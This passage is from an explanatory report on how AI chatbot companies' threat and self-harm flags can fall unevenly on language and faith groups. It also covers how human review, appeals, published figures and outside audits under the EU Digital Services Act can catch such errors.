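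Suspending a flag that reliably catches attackers could lead to deaths. The case for suspension is strongest when the flag finds few real threats, another system would catch most of them, and the response to being flagged is severe. Suspending a self-harm flag that only prompts a helpline number would usually do more harm than the bias does.

### When accurate flags still fall unevenly

All these repairs address mistakes. But suppose group B really has 20 dangerous people among its million members, twice the rate in group A. If the software detects 80% of them and 7.4% of its flags are correct, both the same as in group A, it will catch 16 dangerous people and wrongly flag 200 harmless ones. A harmless member of group B then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 1 in 10,000 in group A. This gap doesn't come from any special mistake about group B, and people disagree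 about whether it is fair.

One side holds that the flags are fair because they are equally accurate in both groups, with 7.4% of the people flagged in each being dangerous. To equalise wrongful flags, the company would have to ignore evidence about some people in group B or act on weaker evidence in group A. If it missed more dangerous people as a result, their victims would be harmed for the sake of that equality.

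The other side holds that an innocent person should not face extra suspicion because of what others in the group have done. Amsterdam took a similar view when it chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. By that measure, its original model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. But 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged, so by the first side's measure the model treated Dutch applicants worse.

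Extra suspicion can also keep people from asking for help. Suppose 5,000 members of group B would tell the chatbot this year that they feel suicidal. If 2% stay silent because they fear the police, 100 people miss an offer of support. Dangerous people may also stop typing their plans. If a quarter of them do, the software's detection rate in the group falls from 80% to 60%, the same drop that the higher threshold causes. These numbers are invented, and the actual effect could be much smaller, but someone who considers only accuracy would overlook it.

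The case for accurate flags is stronger when a flag leads to a helpline message. Harmless people in group B receive one extra unneeded message per 10,000 people, and equalising the rates could leave someone in danger without support. This holds only if the message is mild, leaves no lasting record and does not trigger an automatic police referral.

In both groups, 25 of every 27 people flagged are harmless, so the company shouldn't send police to anyone because of the flag alone. Suppose that careful review removes most of the mistakes, until half of the people still flagged in each group are dangerous. The company would then report 16 harmless people in group B and 72 in group A. A harmless member of group B would still be twice as likely to be reported as a harmless member of group A.

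Whether the remaining gap is acceptable depends on why the company suspected those 16 people. If each wrote what looked like a threat against a particular person, and the company would have reported the same words from someone in group A, it judged them by their own conduct. The higher rate is still a burden on the group, but removing it would mean ignoring threats. If the company reported them partly because they prayed or wrote in a certain dialect, and those signals don't help predict who within the group is a threat, it held other people's conduct against them, and an accurate group average doesn't justify that when the result is a police visit.

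## How reviewers, appeals and outside auditors can catch errors

A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation can recognise a prayer or a figure of speech that the software mistook for a threat. If the reviewer makes the same mistake, the user may be able to appeal. But reviewers and appeals deal with one case at a time, so neither shows whether the mistakes fall mostly on one group. To find a pattern, outsiders need published figures or an auditor who can see the company's records.

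| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A joke, quotation or prayer that the software misread | Misreadings the reviewer shares with the software; dangerous people the software never flagged |
| Appeals | Mistaken bans that users contest | Flags and referrals that users never hear about; mistakes against people who don't appeal |
| Published figures | Gaps between languages or regions, and changes over time | The cause of a gap; minorities who write in the majority's language |
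| Outside audit | Patterns across many cases; false or inconsistent reporting | Anything the company keeps from the auditor |

### How a score sways the reviewer

Human moderators are good at using context but can bring their own biases, as *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) notes. They can also adopt the software's bias if they see its score before they read the conversation. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

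The invented company's software wrongly flags 900 harmless people in group A and 200 in group B, which is smaller and has twice the rate of mistaken flags. If reviewers who can't see the scores wrongly uphold 10% of these flags in each group, group B's rate is still twice group A's. But suppose reviewers see the scores, accept every flag above 95, and wrongly uphold 10% of the rest. If a dialect pushes half of group B's mistaken flags above 95, compared with a quarter of group A's, reviewers will wrongly uphold about 290 flags in group A and 110 in group B. Human review will then have widened the gap, making group B's rate 3.4 times group A's.

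A company can measure how seeing risk scores affects reviewers' verdicts by giving the same conversations to two groups of reviewers and showing the scores to only one. It can also use the scores to decide which conversations reviewers read first, but hide the scores until the reviewer has recorded a verdict.

Giving reviewers reasons may work better than giving them a number. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations by asking people to judge whether statements were toxic and showing some of them a short account of the prejudice each statement implied. On difficult toxic statements, explanations written by experts raised accuracy by 7.2%, but imperfect ones generated by a model raised it by only 2.4%. These figures concern abuse that people might otherwise miss, so they don't show how well explanations protect harmless users. A fluent but wrong explanation of why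 a prayer is a threat might persuade a reviewer to uphold a flag they would otherwise have dismissed.

### Hiding names and locations

The best evidence on hiding people's identities comes from academic publishing. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) describes an experiment at a computer science conference in which four reviewers judged each paper, but only two could see the authors' names. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) reports that reviewers who saw the names were 1.76 times as likely to recommend papers by famous authors and 1.67 times as likely to recommend papers from top institutions.

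The evidence on gender is more mixed, as *Case for the double-blind peer review* (2018) acknowledges. Hiding names also works imperfectly because, as *Prestige over merit* (2025) points out, reviewers often recognise well-known authors anyway. Someone reviewing chats is unlikely to recognise the user, but may still infer their religion from a prayer or their ethnicity from a dialect. Hiding the account name "Mohammed" prevents bias against the name, but the reviewer could still misread a prayer.

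Hiding a user's location from reviewers can do harm. "They're going to bomb us tonight" probably expresses fear if the user is in Kyiv during an air raid, but if the user is in Leeds, it could be a delusion or a warning about a real plot. Reviewers also need the location to know which police force to call.

The company could hide the user's name, location and payment details until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict, then reveal whatever the reviewer needs and record a second verdict. If reviewers often change "dismiss" to "uphold" after seeing a login from Pakistan, but rarely after seeing one from Portugal, the company should investigate whether they are reacting to the country rather than the conversation.

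### Language and agreement between reviewers

Reviewers also need to know the dialect they are reading, and some of Meta's Arabic reviewers didn't. The EU's reporting template includes the number of moderators a platform employs in each language, according to Maynard, who has catalogued the template's contents. But a moderator from Casablanca may count as an Arabic moderator without knowing Iraqi idioms. It would be more useful to report the share of flagged Iraqi chats read by someone fluent in Iraqi Arabic.

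To find out how much a verdict depends on who reads the case, a company can give the same chats to two reviewers who work separately. Simple agreement is misleading when most verdicts are "dismiss", because two people who dismissed nearly everything at random would usually agree. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

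Suppose two reviewers read 100 flagged chats in English and each upholds 10 flags, 8 of them the same. They agree on 96 chats. They would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.78. Two other reviewers read 100 flagged chats in a dialect and also uphold 10 flags each, but only 2 of them are the same. They agree on 84 chats, but kappa is only 0.11, so whether someone who writes in the dialect keeps their account depends largely on which reviewer gets the case.

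Two reviewers can agree because they misread an idiom in the same way, so high agreement doesn't prove that their verdicts are right. The company should also give reviewers unmarked test chats that speakers of the dialect have already judged, and calculate reviewers' error rates on them for each language.

### What appeals show

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, Anthropic had reversed 1,700.

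| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Reversals per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes while banning nearly eight times as many accounts, or its staff may have become more willing to correct them. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by reason, language or region, so outsiders can't tell whether one faulty rule in one country caused most of the rise in the success rate.

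OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no worldwide counts of bans, appeals or reversals. Its figures for the first half of 2026 cover government requests for user data and reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI reports on complaints from EU users separately, in spreadsheets required by the Digital Services Act. These spreadsheets list some warnings as suspensions, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so they overstate how often OpenAI suspended someone's access.

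Reversal rates are hard to compare even between companies that publish them, because a high rate could mean that a company makes many mistakes or that it is willing to admit them. The European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the EU's Digital Services Act. Maynard found in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that very large platforms reversed the original decision in 39.1% of the appeals they resolved in the second half of 2025, with rates ranging from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

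Comparisons between groups are even less reliable, because groups can differ in how often they appeal. In the following invented example, the company decides every appeal correctly.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mistaken bans | 100 | 200 |
| Appeals from wrongly banned people | 50 | 20 |
| Appeals from rightly banned people | 50 | 80 |
| Appeals that succeed | 50% | 20% |
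| Mistaken bans left in place | 50 | 180 |

The company made twice as many mistakes about the second group, but that group's lower reversal rate makes its bans look more accurate. People may not appeal because they don't know the language of the form, expect to lose or fear attracting more attention. To avoid this bias, the company can re-examine a random sample of bans in each group, whether or not the user appealed. If about 10% of a group's bans are mistaken, a sample of 400 would measure its error rate to within about three percentage points.

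### Decisions the user never hears about

Users can't appeal a decision they don't know about. OpenAI doesn't promise to notify banned users, and says only that it "may reassess" a decision on appeal. Its list of enforcement actions includes warnings and account closures but not police referrals, so a user could get an account back without learning that the police have their chats.

A company that reports a user to the police because it believes they are about to commit murder has a good reason not to tell them, but that reason weakens over time. The company could tell the user about the referral after a fixed period unless the police show that doing so would endanger someone. Until then, a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first verdict could check every referral. If the company later decides that a referral was wrong, it should tell the police as well as the user.

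A successful appeal should also prevent the same mistake from happening again. LSE's *Instagram’s Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026) describes a survey of 100 pole dancers. Instagram had reduced the reach of some of their posts, and 72% of the dancers said that being able to appeal hadn't improved their experience. Some said Instagram repeatedly flagged posts they had already appealed, and didn't tell them the outcome or the reasons. The survey covered one group with a known grievance, but an AI company could also repeat a mistake if it restored an account and left the mistaken violation on the account's record.

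### Appeals to an outside body

In the EU, social media users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions on such disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. When the Centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It overturned 22 of 36 removals under rules on dangerous organisations and 10 of 18 under rules on suicide and self-harm, though these numbers are small and come only from people who chose to complain.

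In 72% of its decisions, however, the Centre found for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. These default decisions don't show whether the platform had been right. This affects how to read Maynard's finding that outside bodies ruled against platforms in 85.5% of the cases they decided. By the same method, the Centre's figure would be 88%, most of it from default decisions.

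Account bans were the hardest to review. The Centre accepted more than 5,000 complaints about them but received enough material to reach a judgment in fewer than 150 cases, and it overturned about a third of those bans. Its decisions aren't binding, and it doesn't handle complaints about chatbots. Any similar body for chatbots would need the power to obtain the conversation that led to the ban.

People in different countries also use the Centre at very different rates. Germany has the largest population in the EU but ranked fifth in accepted complaints, behind Belgium. Users must complete the form in one of seven languages, so an Arabic-speaking refugee may need help to complain.

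### A useful table

A company could publish a table like the one below every six months. This example uses an invented company with 10 million users in France who write in French and 1 million who write in Arabic. Independent staff re-check a random sample of decisions at each stage, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals for the share that were mistaken.

| Stage | Language | Number | Per million users | Cases re-checked | Mistaken |
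|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | French | 100,000 | 10,000 | 400 | 80% (76–84%) |
| Flagged | Arabic | 20,000 | 20,000 | 400 | 90% (87–93%) |
| Banned | French | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 10% (7–15%) |
| Banned | Arabic | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20% (15–26%) |
| Referred to police | French | 50 | 5 | 50 | 20% (11–33%) |
| Referred to police | Arabic | Fewer than 10 | Not published | All | Not published |

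People who write in Arabic are twice as likely to lose their accounts as people who write in French, and their bans are twice as likely to be mistaken. The company therefore wrongly bans about 400 of every million people who write in Arabic and 100 of every million who write in French. A table that gave only the number of bans would show a twofold gap instead of a fourfold one. The company should publish the same figures for each region, with separate tables for radicalization, self-harm and misuse.

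Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's worldwide figures come close to this. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of its chatbot service that fall under the act. OpenAI discussed accuracy and errors in its EU report for 2024 but gave no error rate for account closures. It said that staff usually review the violations that can lead to a closure, and that experts check the staff's work. It also said that a new moderation model scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test, with consistent improvement across 98% of the languages tested, but a model can improve in every language and still make far more mistakes in some than in others.

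OpenAI already publishes a more detailed table about government requests. For the second half of 2025, it lists requests by type, how many led OpenAI to disclose data, and how many accounts were affected. For example, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data about one account. It could report the referrals it makes on its own initiative in the same way. Its promised Community Safety Report will discuss how effective its safeguards are, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026), a Chinese news report.

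Requiring companies to fill in a standard form isn't enough. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports that eight large platforms filed on the EU's new templates. The templates require accuracy, precision and detection rates for all 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Arabic isn't an official EU language, so even a complete report could omit it.

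Some of the figures were also implausible or contradictory. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for its moderation of users' content but a detection rate of 0.15%. Snapchat reported 19.8 million actions under its own rules in one place and 0.7 million in the EU's public database, though Trujillo and colleagues note that the two should match. Someone would therefore need to check an AI company's table against the underlying records.

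### Objections to publishing detail

Companies have good reason to keep thresholds and trigger phrases secret, because dangerous people could use them to avoid detection. But knowing how many Arabic accounts a company banned by mistake doesn't help anyone plan an attack. Detection rates are more sensitive. If a company revealed that its software missed three-quarters of threats in romanised Hindi, an attacker would know which language to use. The company could give those rates to a regulator or auditor immediately and publish them after fixing the weakness.

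Publishing small numbers could also identify individuals. If OpenAI divided the 200 or so referrals it made in a quarter among 20 countries and five languages, each combination would average about two referrals. A line showing one referral of an Arabic speaker in Iceland might identify that person to neighbours who had seen the police arrive. The company should combine countries or publish yearly totals until the numbers are large enough to prevent this. Combining figures would also hide some real gaps between groups, so an auditor should see the uncombined ones.

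### Audits under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). According to Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, it is the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the duties to assess risks and be audited every year. Anthropic calculated that Claude's EU user numbers for the six months to October 2025 were well below the threshold for designation, so these duties didn't apply to Claude.

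The auditors test whether a company meets its duties under the act, and they can demand relevant data. They don't have to calculate whether the company wrongly flags Muslims more often than other users, though they could ask how it assessed the risk of discrimination. It is also unclear whether designation as a search engine means the audit covers chats that never use search. Companies are legally required to publish their audits, but the accounting firm KPMG found that two services designated in 2024, the shopping site Temu and a pornography site, had published none by December 2025.

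The act also lets researchers collect publicly visible data from large platforms, or apply through a national regulator for internal data they need to study serious risks. The Commission found in December 2025 that X had failed to give researchers effective access even to public data, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Private chats are not publicly visible, so a researcher studying flags would have to apply for internal data.

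### Civil rights audits and what an auditor needs

Social media companies have also hired auditors voluntarily. Facebook's civil rights auditors published their final report in July 2020, the same month that NBC News revealed the Instagram study on race and account closures. The auditors had two years and the company's cooperation, but they could assess only what Facebook chose to show them, and it didn't show them the details of that study.

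BSR's later review of Meta's Arabic and Hebrew enforcement was more useful because it identified specific causes of the gaps. But the published version didn't include percentages, so outsiders couldn't check later whether Meta had closed the gaps.

An auditor of private chats would need the distribution of risk scores, the thresholds, and records of each version of the software. The auditor should choose the sample of flagged and unflagged chats, since a company could otherwise offer only its best decisions. For each reviewed case, the auditor would need to see what the reviewer saw, including any score or translation, and what happened afterwards. The auditor could also run invented messages through the live classifier to check whether the company had tested the same software it uses on customers.

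Reading these chats would further intrude on users' privacy, possibly exposing conversations about suicide or loss of faith. To limit this, the auditor could work on the company's premises with names removed from the chats, start with aggregated summaries, and read full conversations only where the summaries suggest a problem. The contract should let the auditor publish the results without the company's approval, with only personal details and information that would help attackers removed.

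### Proposals for police referrals

According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, the central proposal of New York University's 2026 framework is to require chatbot companies to have, disclose and follow a policy for escalating signs of violence. Companies would be judged on whether they carried out their policies in good faith. The framework would limit reports to the government to credible, specific and imminent threats. It includes privacy protections but does not impose a general duty to monitor chats.

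Publishing the policy would let outsiders object to a rule that treated religious views as a warning sign. But a company can follow a sensible policy and still misread one group's messages, so it also needs to publish error rates for each language.

Others want a duty to report. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante's article for the website of the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC, compares AI companies with banks, which must report suspected money laundering, and health workers, who must report some dangerous patients. It argues that companies will tend not to act if they set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong. That is a fair criticism of a voluntary system, but a law that punished only missed reports would encourage careless ones, so Canada would need to penalize careless reports too.

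After the shooting, Canada's AI minister and OpenAI's chief executive reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged chats before a referral. Such experts could catch mistakes about local slang or faith communities and give a second opinion from outside the company. But more strangers would then be reading private conversations, so the experts should see only cases that OpenAI already intends to refer or finds hard to decide.

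Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* proposes a clear way to report harmful chatbot responses, with deadlines for a reply and human review of high-risk complaints. The same deadlines would help someone whose account a company had mistakenly closed or whose chats it had mistakenly sent to the police.

### A checklist

A company that has done the work should be able to show evidence for each of these:

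- It tests its flags with paired messages that speakers of the dialect or members of the faith have checked, and reports the failures.
- It re-checks random samples of bans, including those nobody appealed, and looks for threats among chats it didn't flag.
- Its reviewers record a verdict before they see the software's score or the user's name.
- People fluent in the user's language and dialect review serious cases, and the company measures their agreement and their errors.
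- It publishes flags, bans and referrals by language and region, with error rates and confidence intervals.
- It tells users about bans and, once it is safe, about referrals. When it reverses a decision, it also clears the user's record and informs the police if they were involved.
- After changing a flag, it tests the new version on fresh conversations and on groups the change wasn't meant to help.
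- It lets an outside auditor choose the cases, test the live software and publish the findings.
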